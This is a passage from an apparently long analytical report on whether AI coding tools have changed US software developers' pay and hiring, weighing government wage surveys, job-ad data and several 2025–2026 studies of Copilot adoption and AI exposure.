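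The gap between low-paid and high-paid developers narrowed. A developer at the 90th percentile earned 2.8 times as much as one at the 10th in 2022, and 2.6 times as much in 2025. The 10th percentile can rise because beginners are paid more, but also because employers stop hiring them. Among programmers, it rose 11% in a year, from $52,190 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, to $57,710 in May 2025, according to WageDex, a site that republishes the Bureau's data. Employers cut 16% of programming jobs that year, so the increase probably occurred because many of the lowest-paid programmers left the occupation, not because they got raises.

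Developers' mean pay rose in real terms while their median pay fell, so some of the growth must have been far from the middle of the pay range. *Software Developers salary* reproduces the May 2024 figures. Between 2022 and 2024, nominal pay rose by 4.6% to 6.7% at the 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, but the mean rose by 8.8%. The bottom tenth earn too little to account for the difference, so pay probably grew fastest among the best-paid tenth. Some of this difference could be measurement error, because one of the six survey rounds behind the 2022 figures still recorded all pay in broad bands.

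Reclassifying programmers as developers could also have lowered the developers' median. The number of programmers fell by about 40,500 between 2022 and 2025, and Levanon, analysing the same survey, attributes part of that fall to this long-running reclassification. If all 40,500 had become developers and each earned less than the developers' median, the 2025 median would have been about $1,700 higher without them. That is less than half of the $4,000 shortfall, so reclassification alone can't explain it.

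In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, by contrast, full-time programmers' median weekly pay rose from $1,772 in 2022 to $2,043 in 2025, a real gain of about 5%. But the median fell by 3% in 2024 and then jumped by 11% in 2025, which is more likely to reflect a small sample than a sudden shortage of programmers. The employer survey is much larger and takes job titles and pay from employers, so its 7% fall is the better estimate.

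### Did employers keep the gains?

In July 2025, The Sling's *Microsoft Says AI Has Boosted Worker Productivity. Their Pay Doesn't Reflect It* argued that employers had kept the benefits of AI. The Sling, which publishes research on competition policy, calculated that programmers' real median pay fell by 5.89% between 2022 and 2024. It also used data from Levels.fyi, where technology workers report their own pay, which showed software engineers' real median pay falling by 2.22% and their managers' rising by 2.61%. Yet in the Copilot experiments, developers with AI had completed 26% more pull requests. The Sling took this combination of lower pay and higher output as support for the idea that employers have enough power over wages to keep the extra value.

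The programmers' figure is correct. Their median pay rose by only 0.9% over the two years, while prices rose by 7.2%. But there were more than eleven times as many developers as programmers in 2022, and developers' real median pay fell by less than half as much. The Sling also argues that even the top tenth of software developers weren't thriving, citing a real fall of 4.11% at the 90th percentile, but that figure is for programmers. Developers' real pay at the 90th percentile fell by only about 0.4%.

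The larger problem is that flat pay does not show that employers have wage-setting power. The Sling argues that workers in a competitive market receive the full value of what they add, so higher productivity should raise their pay. But in the small model of pay, an elasticity of demand of 1 keeps pay flat even if no employer has wage-setting power, because customers receive the whole gain through lower prices.

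There may also have been little gain for developers to keep by 2024, because many weren't using Copilot and autocomplete had increased releases much less than it had increased code. The pay data are also slow to show changes, because each of the survey's estimates combines six rounds of responses. The estimates for May 2022 and May 2024 share two of those rounds, and the May 2025 estimates are the first to share none with May 2022.

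Inflation explains part of the fall in real pay. Employers usually set raises once a year, and many didn't fully anticipate how fast prices would rise. Inflation can't explain why software workers did worse than others, since the typical worker faced the same prices and lost only about 0.3% in real pay over the same two years. But some other professionals also lagged. Between 2022 and 2025, median nominal pay rose by 7% for both developers and accountants, and by 8% for mechanical engineers.

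The Sling's evidence from Microsoft is also weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show how much revenue the company's developers added with AI. Average salaries in Microsoft's H-1B visa applications rose in real terms during the 2010s and stagnated in the 2020s while its profits kept growing, but those profits come from many products. A better test would compare revenue per developer with total pay at firms that adopted AI at different times, and measure how readily developers leave when a rival offers higher pay.

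Employers' wage-setting power may still have played some part, since Raymond and Dillon's hiring results suggest that developers had fewer other offers. The pay figures are consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with weak demand or with customers getting the benefit.

### A more optimistic reading

Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, was more optimistic based on the newer figures. Developers' average pay was slightly up, at $148,000, and pay at the 90th percentile was higher than in 2021. Developers also made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021.

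In the official tables, developers' mean pay rose by 22% between May 2021 and May 2025, while prices rose by about 19%, a real gain of about 2.5%. Developers' share of all US jobs rose from 0.97% to 1.09%. But more than half of the added developer jobs appeared in the first of those four years, before ChatGPT was released, so the job growth isn't evidence that developers have done well since AI tools spread.

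Lemire's result for pay depends on using the mean, which a small number of very large salaries can raise. The real median salary, a better guide to what a typical developer earns, fell by about 6% over the same four years.

The start year matters most when we compare developers with other workers. From 2021 to 2025, median pay rose 12.6% in nominal terms for developers and 11.4% for all occupations, so developers came out slightly ahead. From 2022 to 2025, the increases were 6.9% and 10.1%, so developers fell behind. The results differ because developers' pay rose quickly in a single year, from 2021 to 2022, at the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

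May 2021 is the less reliable starting point. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table for that date, web developers, logisticians and labour relations specialists all have the same median, $37.03 an hour, probably because the survey's old wage bands make medians cluster at certain values. An error of one or two percentage points in the 2021 median would be enough to cancel developers' lead over other workers.

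The choice of price index has had less effect so far. The developers' real median pay would have increased between 2022 and 2025 only if prices had risen by less than 7%, and they rose by about 10%. The choice could matter more in the next release, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that consumer prices rose by 4.2% in the year to May 2026, but by only 2.9% without food and energy. A 3.5% raise that year was a real loss of 0.7% by the full index and a real gain of 0.6% by the narrower one. The full index is the right one for living standards, since developers also buy food and fuel. By that measure, the median has to reach about $141,700 in May 2026 to match its value a year earlier.

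### Shares, bonuses and the highest earners

The official figures leave out shares and most bonuses, which Levels.fyi includes. Levels.fyi's data is therefore more relevant to large technology companies, where median developer pay is close to $300,000, according to figures from *The Economist* that The Sling quotes. If a third of that pay is in shares, a 10% change in the share price changes total pay by more than 3%, which is larger than the 2.22% fall in The Sling's comparison. The Sling acknowledges that its pay figures may miss workers' gains from rising technology shares, so its conclusion that employees got little from the AI boom is least certain for those who hold the most shares.

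When a company's share price rises, employees who already hold shares gain just as outside investors do, which isn't quite the same as getting a raise. Employers often set new grants in dollars, so after the share price has doubled, a new recruit may receive half as many shares. The gain then goes to employees who joined early and doesn't raise market pay for developers.

Levels.fyi also has a selection problem. It covers the best-paying companies and places, and different people report their pay each year. Developers may be most likely to report when they have a new offer, which is often higher than what their colleagues earn. In a slow year, fewer people have such offers, so the median could fall even if nobody took a pay cut. The managers' 2.61% rise could also come from a change in who reports, if companies removed junior managers first. Stack Overflow's annual developer survey is voluntary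 too, so its respondents' countries and experience levels can change each year. A change of 2% in either source is too small to interpret with much confidence.

A few AI specialists earn far more than other developers. *The Economist*, again as quoted by The Sling, described the pay of some "superstar coders" as "going ballistic". Such pay can distort an average. If 1,000 developers each had a $10 million salary, they would raise the mean for all 1.7 million US developers by nearly $6,000, or 4%, but leave the median almost unchanged. The employer survey misses most of these specialists' pay because much of it is probably in shares and signing bonuses.

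In the survey, the mean pay of computer research scientists, the official occupation closest to AI research, fell from $155,880 in May 2022 to $153,930 in May 2025, a real fall of about 10%, although their number grew by 10%. The number of data scientists, many of whom build or apply AI models, rose by 64%, to 262,440, and their real median pay rose by about 6%, as we would expect if demand were strong. But even the data scientists' median, about $120,000, is below that of ordinary developers, so the very high AI salaries must belong to a very small group.

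### Which pattern do the figures resemble?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups developers and programmers with software testers, web developers and web designers. Between them, these five occupations show all four patterns that the two mechanisms could produce.

| Change, May 2022 to May 2025 | Jobs | Real median pay | Real mean pay | Pattern, judged by the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +10% | −3% | +1% | Lower skill barrier |
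| Computer programmers | −31% | −7% | −7% | Higher productivity, inelastic demand |
| Software testers | −5% | −5% | −4% | Higher productivity, inelastic demand |
| Web developers | −21% | +7% | +3% | Higher skill barrier |
| Web and digital interface designers | +16% | +14% | +5% | Higher productivity, elastic demand |

AI probably didn't have four different effects on such closely related jobs. The rise in web developers' pay is probably a composition effect, caused by the lowest-paid leaving. Levanon points out that programmers' work is also the easiest part of software development to send abroad, so offshoring could explain the fall in their pay and jobs.

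Combining the five occupations avoids the problem of people moving between them. The group's employment rose by 5% and its real mean pay by almost 2%, which is consistent with higher productivity and elastic demand. But about two-thirds of that pay rise came from the growing share of developers, who earn more than most of the others. If the mix of occupations had stayed as it was in 2022, real mean pay would have risen by only about 0.6%.

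Developers matter most because they make up more than three-quarters of the group. The table classes them by their median pay, which fell. Judged by the mean, their pay and jobs both rose, which fits higher productivity with elastic demand instead. With an elasticity of labour supply of 1 and an elasticity of demand of 1.5, the formulas for separating the two effects give these results:

| | Growth in the number of qualified people | Upward shift in demand for developers |
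|---|---|---|
| Using median pay | 13% | 5% |
| Using mean pay | 9% | 12% |

On both measures, firms wanted more developers in 2025 than in 2022, and more people were able and willing to do the work. AI need not have caused either increase. Universities produced three more years of computing graduates, and programmers who became developers could account for as many as a quarter of the added jobs. Demand for developers was also growing before AI could write much code. Their number rose by 12% in the year to May 2022. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom then put downward pressure on demand. To measure AI's effect, researchers have to compare software workers with people who faced the same inflation and hiring slump but whose work AI changed less.

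## Has pay grown more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI?

Pay has probably grown slightly more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, but estimates of the gap vary widely and are hard to apply to developers. Two American studies from the summer of 2026 found slower growth, while a third, from September, looked at job advertisements and found faster growth. The studies also differ on whether software developers are among the workers most exposed to AI.

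### Pay in office industries

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, studied American industries that depend heavily on office work, such as information, finance and professional services. They scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that a language model could do or speed up, using an index by Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They then used difference-in-differences to compare how pay changed in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations after the release of ChatGPT.

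Their first dataset was the OEWS employer survey from 2018 to 2025, divided into 3,092 combinations of occupation and industry. They compared occupations within the same industry and year, so a slump across all of software publishing, for example, wouldn't affect the result. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with a 4.9% fall in real median pay by 2025. They detected no change in employment.

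Their second dataset, from Revelio Labs, runs to June 2026 and let them compare occupations within the same firm. Over the same range of exposure, starting pay for new positions was 5.8% lower on average after ChatGPT's release, and 10.8% lower by 2026. Most of Revelio's starting pay figures are estimates, but the pay stated in job advertisements was lower too, by 8.7% in 2026. A larger fall in Revelio's data makes sense because firms can change pay for new recruits faster than pay for all their staff.

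The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is very wide. Most people in the employer data work in occupations that score around 0.55, and a small group scores close to zero. That group probably includes cleaners and security guards, who often work for firms that provide support services to other businesses. Developers have more in common with other office workers. For a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile, or from about 0.33 to 0.58, the same 2025 estimate implies a fall of only 2%, or about $2,700 a year for a developer on the median salary.

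Most software firms are in the information or professional services industries. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of AI exposure corresponded to a fall in starting pay of about 8% in information and 4% in professional services. These figures cover all occupations in each industry, not just developers.

### How solid is the decline?

The direction of the result is fairly solid. The estimates barely changed when Azar and colleagues accounted for how easily people in each occupation can work from home and for new recruits' education and experience. Their strictest test compared employees of the same firm and occupation in different cities, where the detailed mix of jobs had differed slightly before ChatGPT. A national slump in one occupation couldn't produce a gap in this comparison, yet the estimated effect of exposure was nearly twice as large.

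The size of the decline is much less certain. In analyzing the employer survey, Azar and colleagues gave more weight to occupations whose exposure was unusual given their other characteristics, to make the more and less exposed groups more alike. Without this weighting, the estimated average decline since ChatGPT's release is about 1.3% instead of 4.6%. The estimate also shrank from 6.7% in 2024 to 4.9% in 2025, even though AI use was growing and the survey's three-year averaging should have delayed any effect.

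In the Revelio results, starting pay fell by 5.8% overall, but by only 4.2% in junior positions, 2.5% in mid-level ones and a statistically insignificant 1.8% in senior ones. If the mix of positions had stayed the same, the overall fall should have been somewhere between those figures. Perhaps exposed occupations filled relatively more junior positions, which would account for part of the 5.8%. That would be surprising, since payroll data show employers cutting back on young workers in these occupations. The samples for each rank also differ, which may explain the discrepancy.

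The decline in junior positions appears at all ages, and the largest estimate is for junior workers over 40. A career changer who becomes a junior developer at 45 may therefore face the same problem as a new graduate.

### Fewer people are changing jobs

Workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to change jobs. Before ChatGPT, about 9.7% of workers a year left their job and started another within 90 days. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure lowered that rate by 2.8 percentage points. The share who left and went longer without work didn't change noticeably. This fits Raymond and Dillon's finding that firms with Copilot cut back on hiring rather than on existing staff.

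Fewer job moves could give employers more power to set wages. Azar and colleagues tested this by estimating how strongly a firm's pay influences whether its workers leave. The influence weakened after ChatGPT's release, especially in the most exposed occupations. From these estimates, they calculated *h*, the elasticity of labour supply to one firm, which fell from 10.3 to 5.9 for the most exposed fifth. The formula *h/(1 + h)* gives the share of the revenue added by a firm's last worker that the firm pays in wages. That share would fall from 91% to 85%, lowering pay by about 6%.

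But *h* also fell for the least exposed fifth, from 3.7 to about 2.7, and the formula gives a pay cut of about 7% for that group. So employers may have gained power over pay generally, but these figures don't explain why exposed occupations fell behind. Azar and colleagues treat the calculation as an illustration and note that weaker demand for exposed work could also leave people with fewer alternatives.

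Pay could also have fallen without a change in employment because demand for exposed workers fell while the number of qualified people grew. In the small model of pay, with a labour supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 1.5, a 4.9% fall in pay with no change in jobs implies that demand fell by about 7% and the number of qualified people grew by about 5%, both relative to less exposed occupations. AI could have caused both changes by taking over tasks and reducing the skill needed to do the work. The end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have caused them, if it left more graduates competing for fewer openings.

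### Apollo's 11 occupations

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) measured exposure by actual AI use, using the Anthropic Economic Index. The index draws on conversations with Claude to estimate how many of an occupation's tasks people already do with Claude's help. Edlich and Slok matched these scores to OEWS pay data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025.

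They report that real mean pay in occupations scoring at least 0.5 grew 6.7% less after 2022 than pay in other occupations (95% confidence interval about 3% to 10%). They find no significant effect on employment, and suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

Only 11 of the 321 occupations score 0.5 or more, and nearly half the people in them are customer service representatives. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 0.75, and software testers and database architects also score at least 0.5. Software developers score only 0.29, so Edlich and Slok put them in the comparison group. The paper's appendix shows that these occupations fared differently from one another between 2022 and 2024.

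| | AI score | Change in real mean pay | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −6.1% | −17.2% |
| Database architects | 0.58 | −2.7% | +3.7% |
| Software testers | 0.52 | −2.9% | +1.7% |
| Web developers | 0.48 | +5.1% | −11.0% |
| Software developers | 0.29 | +1.3% | +7.8% |

The 6.7% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. When Edlich and Slok lowered the cutoff to 0.4, the gap was 1.9%, and when they raised it to 0.6, the gap was 1.7% and not statistically significant. They say the main result falls between these two estimates, but it is more than three times as large as either.

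The 6.7% is probably the effect of going from an exposure score of 0 to 1, not the gap between high- and low-exposure occupations. The paper gives an estimate for blue-collar occupations, none of which scores anywhere near 0.5, so a comparison of the two groups would have had no high-exposure blue-collar occupations to measure.

On that reading, the effect is much smaller. The 11 high-exposure occupations score about 0.63 on average and the others about 0.16, so pay in the high-exposure group would have fallen about 3% relative to the others. A developer, with a score of 0.29, would have lost about 0.8% in pay compared with someone in an occupation with the average score of 0.17, or about $1,200 a year at developers' mean pay. A programmer would have lost about 4%.

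Edlich and Slok found no significant effect in the best-paid quarter of occupations, which includes developers, and suggest that high earners may be better able to absorb or benefit from AI. But the estimate for this group is a fall of 2.8%, with an interval from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 3%, which is too imprecise to show that high earners were unaffected. The largest effect, a 24.3% fall in service occupations, comes from a small sample, and Edlich and Slok advise interpreting it with caution.

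### What other economists made of it

*AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), summarizes a CNBC article in which economists commented on AI and pay. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute accepted that AI might reduce demand for some jobs and hold down their pay, but thought Apollo's sample too small to be convincing. He added that if AI makes software cheaper to develop, a firm may spend the savings in other departments and increase demand for workers there. Exposed workers would then fall behind those workers even if their own pay hadn't dropped.

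Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) raises a similar problem. Building data centres has increased demand for electricians and construction workers, who have little exposure to AI, and their raises would widen Apollo's gap. The paper's appendix shows that construction labourers' real pay rose by 3% between 2022 and 2024.

Even so, strong raises elsewhere don't seem to be the main explanation. In the appendix data, with each occupation weighted equally, real pay fell by about 0.9% in the 11 exposed occupations and rose by about 0.4% in the others over those two years. The gap of 1.3 percentage points is small, and most of it comes from the fall in exposed occupations. Azar and colleagues also largely avoid the problem, because they leave out the construction industry and compare people within the same industry or firm.

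Daron Acemoglu was more sceptical, saying there was still no convincing evidence that AI had significantly affected pay in any industry or group. Many occupations don't yet make much use of specialized AI tools. But he saw growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs. He expected AI in the United States to eventually lower pay more than it reduced the number of jobs, because people there change jobs often and have a fairly weak safety net.

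### Faster growth in advertised pay

On September 17, 2026, Jack Kennedy of Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, published a study that seems to contradict the other two. According to Four-Leaf's *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026), Kennedy ranked occupations by how many of their required skills generative AI could perform or reshape, then tracked the pay stated in American job advertisements. Since 2021, advertised pay had risen by about 46% in the most exposed third of occupations, which includes software development, and by 25% in the least exposed third, which includes nursing and food service. It had risen by 41% in the middle third and 39% overall, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026).

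In the employer survey, developers' median pay rose by less than 13% between 2021 and 2025, far less than the 46%. Much of the difference is probably due to a change in which jobs employers advertise. In 2021, entry-level jobs made up 29% of the salaried advertisements in the most exposed occupations, and senior jobs made up 22%. By 2026, the entry-level share had fallen to 10% and the senior share had risen to 47%.

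That shift alone can raise average advertised pay a lot. Suppose entry-level jobs pay $90,000, mid-level jobs $130,000 and senior jobs $170,000 in both 2021 and 2026. Average advertised pay would still rise by 14%, from about $127,000 with the 2021 mix of jobs to about $145,000 with the 2026 mix. The least exposed occupations shifted towards senior jobs by only about a third as much, so the shift raised their average advertised pay less.

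Kennedy used three difference-in-differences models to estimate how much faster advertised pay grew in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

| What the model holds constant | Extra growth in advertised pay |
|---|---|
| Mix of occupations | 5.7% |
| Job titles | 4.7% |
| Mix of seniority within each occupation | 2.4% (not statistically significant) |

The 2.4% figure is the most relevant for a developer who wants to know whether the same job now pays more. Comparing identical job titles doesn't fully control for seniority, because "software engineer" can describe someone with two years of experience or with ten. Kennedy warns that holding seniority constant may remove part of AI's effect, if AI is the reason employers advertise fewer junior jobs. But that part is a change in who gets hired, and it doesn't raise pay for any particular job.

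The difference between junior and senior jobs depends on the starting year. Measured from 2021, advertised pay in senior jobs grew much more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, but in entry-level jobs it grew only 2 points more. Measured from 2022, the gap was much more similar across levels, and was about 5 points for entry-level jobs. Most of the estimates weren't statistically significant, and Kennedy calls the pattern only suggestive. It doesn't show that advertised pay for juniors has collapsed. The juniors who get hired may be doing reasonably well while many others can't find a job.

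Indeed Hiring Lab found in a separate analysis that senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software development postings between May 2025 and May 2026. This continuing shift toward senior roles could keep raising average advertised pay for developers.

Pay-transparency laws could also have distorted the figures. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, California and Washington began requiring many employers to state pay in job advertisements. Both states have many well-paid technology jobs, and some of those jobs may have entered the salary data for the first time that year. Unless the comparison fully accounts for location and employer, their addition could look like rising pay in exposed occupations.

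### Why the results disagree

The main estimates measure different things.

| Study | Measure of pay | Measure of AI exposure | Change in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | Median pay of employees, to 2025 | Tasks AI could do or speed up | −4.9% |
| Azar and colleagues | Advertised pay, to June 2026 | Tasks AI could do or speed up | −8.7% |
| Edlich and Slok | Mean pay of employees, to 2025 | Tasks people already do with Claude | −6.7% |
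| Kennedy, for Indeed | Advertised pay, to 2026 | Skills AI could perform or reshape | +2.4% to +5.7% |

The use of advertised pay alone can't explain why the studies disagree, because Azar and colleagues found that advertised pay fell, while Kennedy found that it rose. Waldron also found that it rose faster in exposed occupations in Indiana, but a study of Beijing by He and colleagues found that it fell in the more exposed neighbourhoods.

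A better explanation is that Azar and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm. Suppose one firm offers developers $200,000, another offers $100,000, and each places half of the job advertisements. Average advertised pay is $150,000. If the better-paying firm then places two-thirds of the advertisements, the average rises to about $167,000, or 11% more, although neither firm has changed its offer. A comparison within each firm would show no increase. Kennedy's models adjust for occupation, job title or seniority, but according to Four-Leaf, none compares jobs within the same firm.

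Comparing jobs within a firm, however, misses the raises developers get by changing firms. If AI helps the best-paying software companies grow, developers who move to them earn more. The higher average pay in job advertisements may therefore reflect real opportunities for some developers, even if it greatly exaggerates the change in pay for a given job.

The average fall in starting pay in Revelio's data also drops from 5.8% to about 2.5% if every combination of firm, occupation and city counts equally. Together with the unweighted 1.3% from the employer survey and the 1.7% and 1.9% in Apollo's alternative tests, this suggests that the larger estimates depend heavily on how the comparison is made. A small fall is still most likely, because the estimates that hold the employer or industry constant are all negative.

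The studies also start from different dates. The 2021 figures for advertised pay come from the middle of a hiring boom, while Azar and colleagues measured changes from 2022. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, job postings for exposed occupations began to fall relative to others before 2022, with no clear change in that trend after ChatGPT's release. A simple before-and-after comparison of postings would wrongly attribute that older trend to AI. Azar and colleagues checked for this problem and found no systematic difference in pay trends before 2022, which makes their result more credible.

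Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll research found that employers had adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, while Azar and colleagues found a change in pay and none in total employment. These findings can both be true. Young workers are a small part of most occupations, so a large fall in their employment may hardly affect the total. Azar and colleagues' largest pay effects are also for new positions, which make up a small part of a payroll.

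### Are developers highly exposed?

Developers are in the most exposed group in Kennedy's study but in the less exposed group in Apollo's. A developer who takes Kennedy's study as evidence that AI raises pay for people like them, or Apollo's as evidence that AI lowers pay for other people, is relying on a classification that may be wrong.

The Anthropic index almost certainly underestimates developers' exposure. It assigns conversations with Claude to the tasks in official occupational descriptions, where writing code is mainly a programmer's task. Many of the people asking Claude for code must be developers, because the employer survey shows about 18 times as many developers as programmers. Edlich and Slok cite a survey by Bick and colleagues (2026), which found that classifying AI use from chat logs puts too much of it under generic activities such as programming and editing, and too little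 under the broader purpose of the work. A developer who uses Claude to build a payment system may be counted in the index as a programmer writing code.

Different ways of measuring exposure agree only moderately. Edlich and Slok calculated correlations between five indices, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Three indices of what AI could do have correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 with one another. The Anthropic index has a correlation of 0.65 with the one that Azar and colleagues used, so each accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other. The correlation between two measures of actual use, the Anthropic index and one based on Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, is 0.55.

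An index of what AI could do may rate an occupation as highly exposed even though hardly anyone in it uses AI. An index of actual use avoids this problem, but pay can affect use. Firms have more reason to buy AI tools for expensive workers, for example, so a link between use and pay doesn't prove that AI changed pay. When Azar and colleagues replaced their index with the Anthropic one, the fall in starting pay for each point of exposure was less than a third as large. They treat that result as descriptive because pay can affect use.

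Even a perfect measure of AI use would not show whether AI raises or lowers developers' pay. In the CNBC article, David Autor argued that exposure alone can't predict what will happen to pay or employment, again citing accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose pay moved in opposite directions. The average effect across exposed occupations can be close to zero even if AI greatly raises pay in some and lowers it in others. The same could be true within software development if juniors lose pay while seniors gain. A Dallas Fed analysis, also mentioned in the CNBC article, found no direct link between exposure and pay overall, but found signs of downward pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience.

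## Are employers hiring more developers or fewer?

The United States has more software developers than in 2022, but employers are hiring more slowly, and beginners have lost the most. It is less clear how much of the slowdown AI has caused. Two studies of companies that bought GitHub Copilot have conflicting results on whether those companies then hired more engineers or fewer.

### Opposite results from Copilot

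Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, found more hiring, mostly of beginners. Raymond and Dillon found much less. Their study of contract reviews is the best evidence so far that AI tools have changed hiring. In the table of the two studies, the entry-level figure for Baird and colleagues comes from Amor's interview with Carpanelli, *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*.

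| | Baird and colleagues | Raymond and Dillon |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | About 26,000 | 5,425, mostly large |
| Period | 2018 to 2024 | January 2021 to June 2025 |
| Comparison | Adopters and similar firms without Copilot | Firms with earlier and later contract reviews |
| Measure | Chance of hiring an engineer in a given month | Number of people hired |
| All software engineers or technical staff | 3% to 5% higher | 36% lower (95% interval 3% to 65%) |
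| Junior engineers | 6.6% higher | 45% lower (95% interval 1% to 85%) |

Baird and colleagues work at LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Dillon works at Microsoft, so a commercial interest can't explain why their results differ.

The choice of measure explains a little of the difference. Baird and colleagues record whether a firm hired at least one engineer in a month, not how many it hired. Suppose a firm hires five engineers in an average month, at random times, and then cuts that by 36%, to 3.2. Its chance of hiring at least one in a given month falls only from 99% to 96%, so a large cut in hiring would appear as a small fall in this measure. But Baird and colleagues found a rise.

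### Growing firms adopt first

The disagreement is probably mainly because firms that were already growing bought Copilot first. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that had adopted Copilot by June 2025 had expanded their software engineering staff by an average of 15.6% between 2021 and 2022, before the business version went on sale. Firms that hadn't adopted Copilot had expanded theirs by 10.3%.

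A tool that reduces hiring can appear to increase it if faster-growing firms are more likely to buy it. Suppose that without AI, one firm's staff would grow by 8% a year and another's by 3%. The faster-growing firm buys Copilot, which cuts its growth to 6%. That is still twice the other firm's growth, so someone comparing the two would conclude that Copilot had created jobs. When Raymond and Dillon made a simple comparison of this kind, Copilot seemed to increase the number of software engineers by 1.8%.

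Baird and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by comparing adopters with similar firms. They also checked share prices and found no sign that adopters already had better financial prospects. But a firm can plan to expand its software team without affecting its share price, and many firms have no listed shares. Carpanelli accepted in the interview with Amor that early adopters aren't a random sample and that the extra hiring partly reflects what those firms were already like.

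Raymond and Dillon relied instead on the dates of contract reviews, which GitHub and its customers had fixed before the business version of Copilot went on sale. They calculated the 36% by dividing a review's effect on hiring by its effect on Copilot adoption. A review raised the share of firms with Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points, and it lowered technical hiring by 0.087 in logs, or about 8%, on average across all firms. Most firms would have made the same decision about Copilot whatever the date of their review. If the whole fall in hiring came from the 19.3% of firms that had Copilot because of the review, hiring at those firms must have fallen by 0.087/0.193, or 0.45 in logs, which is 36%.

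The division also multiplies any error by about five. If reviews led some firms to trim their technology budgets for other reasons, even a small cut would look like a large effect of Copilot. This is unlikely, because hiring of software engineers fell by about 35% but Raymond and Dillon detected no change in hiring of the engineers who run a firm's systems and infrastructure. Those engineers write less code, and a budget cut should have threatened their jobs too. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain because the interval includes both a negligible fall and a very large one.

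### Where the 36% applies

The estimate describes firms that bought Copilot earlier than they otherwise would have because a contract review came up. It doesn't describe firms that would have bought it at the first opportunity or firms that never wanted it. An eager firm may have bought Copilot because it had a lot of software to build, and it could well have hired more engineers afterwards. Some of the gap between the two studies may therefore reflect real differences between firms.

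The firms in the sample are also unusually large and old, with averages of about 8,300 employees and 47 years in business. Together they employ about 1.6 million technical workers in the United States, so they matter a great deal for developers' pay, but the sample doesn't show what start-ups did. Raymond and Dillon point out that the people these firms didn't hire may have found work at other firms or in other roles. The estimates also cover mainly 2023 and 2024, before autonomous agents.

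Even so, a 36% cut in hiring is large enough to shrink a workforce without any dismissals. In September 2022, the average firm in the sample hired new staff equal to about 2.5% of its workforce and lost 1.8%. If these rates also applied to technical staff, the cut would turn monthly growth of 0.7% into a monthly decline of 0.2%.

Junior hiring seems to have fallen because junior engineers' jobs involve more coding. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate, from a million descriptions of people's jobs, how much of each job consisted of writing, testing and documenting code. Hiring fell more in jobs with more coding. After accounting for this, they detected no further fall in junior hiring. Junior hiring also held up in systems and infrastructure. If firms had simply been cutting their least experienced recruits, as they often do in a slump, it should have fallen there too.

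### Junior and senior staff at the same firm

Another way to account for firm growth is to compare junior and senior staff within the same firm, because growth should normally increase both. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) made this comparison using the online résumés of workers at about 280,000 American firms in all industries. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Fewer than 4% of firms met this test, but they employed 16% of the workers.

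In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. The comparison within firms gave almost the same figure. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave, so the fall came from slower hiring. The decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, although the study doesn't report a separate figure for software developers.

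Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, before most of these firms had advertised their first AI job, which casts doubt on AI as the cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. If employers overestimated AI, some of these jobs may come back. Alternatively, the end of the pandemic boom may have hit juniors at these firms especially hard. To check this, Hosseini and Lichtinger measured junior employment relative to the date of each firm's first AI job advertisement. It held steady in the two years before that date, began to fall about six months after it, and was 8% lower after two years. A national slump is unlikely to have caused declines timed so closely to each firm's first advertisement.

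The same study contains a rare test of whether AI lets beginners do experts' work. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched the text of job advertisements to a standard list of tasks. At firms that adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it became less common in junior advertisements, although the result was only borderline significant. Tasks that had mostly belonged to senior staff did not move into junior advertisements, though we would expect some to if AI had lowered the skill barrier inside these firms. Employers seem to have taken work away from juniors without giving them harder work.

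Autor and Thompson's model is hard to apply to junior developers. In the model, a lower skill barrier reduces pay but brings in more people. So far, pay data have shown no clear collapse for juniors, but employers have hired fewer of them. This looks more like the fall in demand that occurs when AI takes over a job's main task. The lower barrier may still be drawing in people who program outside these jobs, such as freelancers and employees in other departments who build their own tools.

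### More experience for the same job title

Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, studied software developers using a database that covers nearly all American online job advertisements. In the year after ChatGPT's release, developer advertisements asking for three years' experience or less fell by 14% to 15% relative to those asking for four years or more. Junior advertisements also fell relative to senior ones in other computing occupations, but by less. The researchers found no clear change for mechanical engineers.

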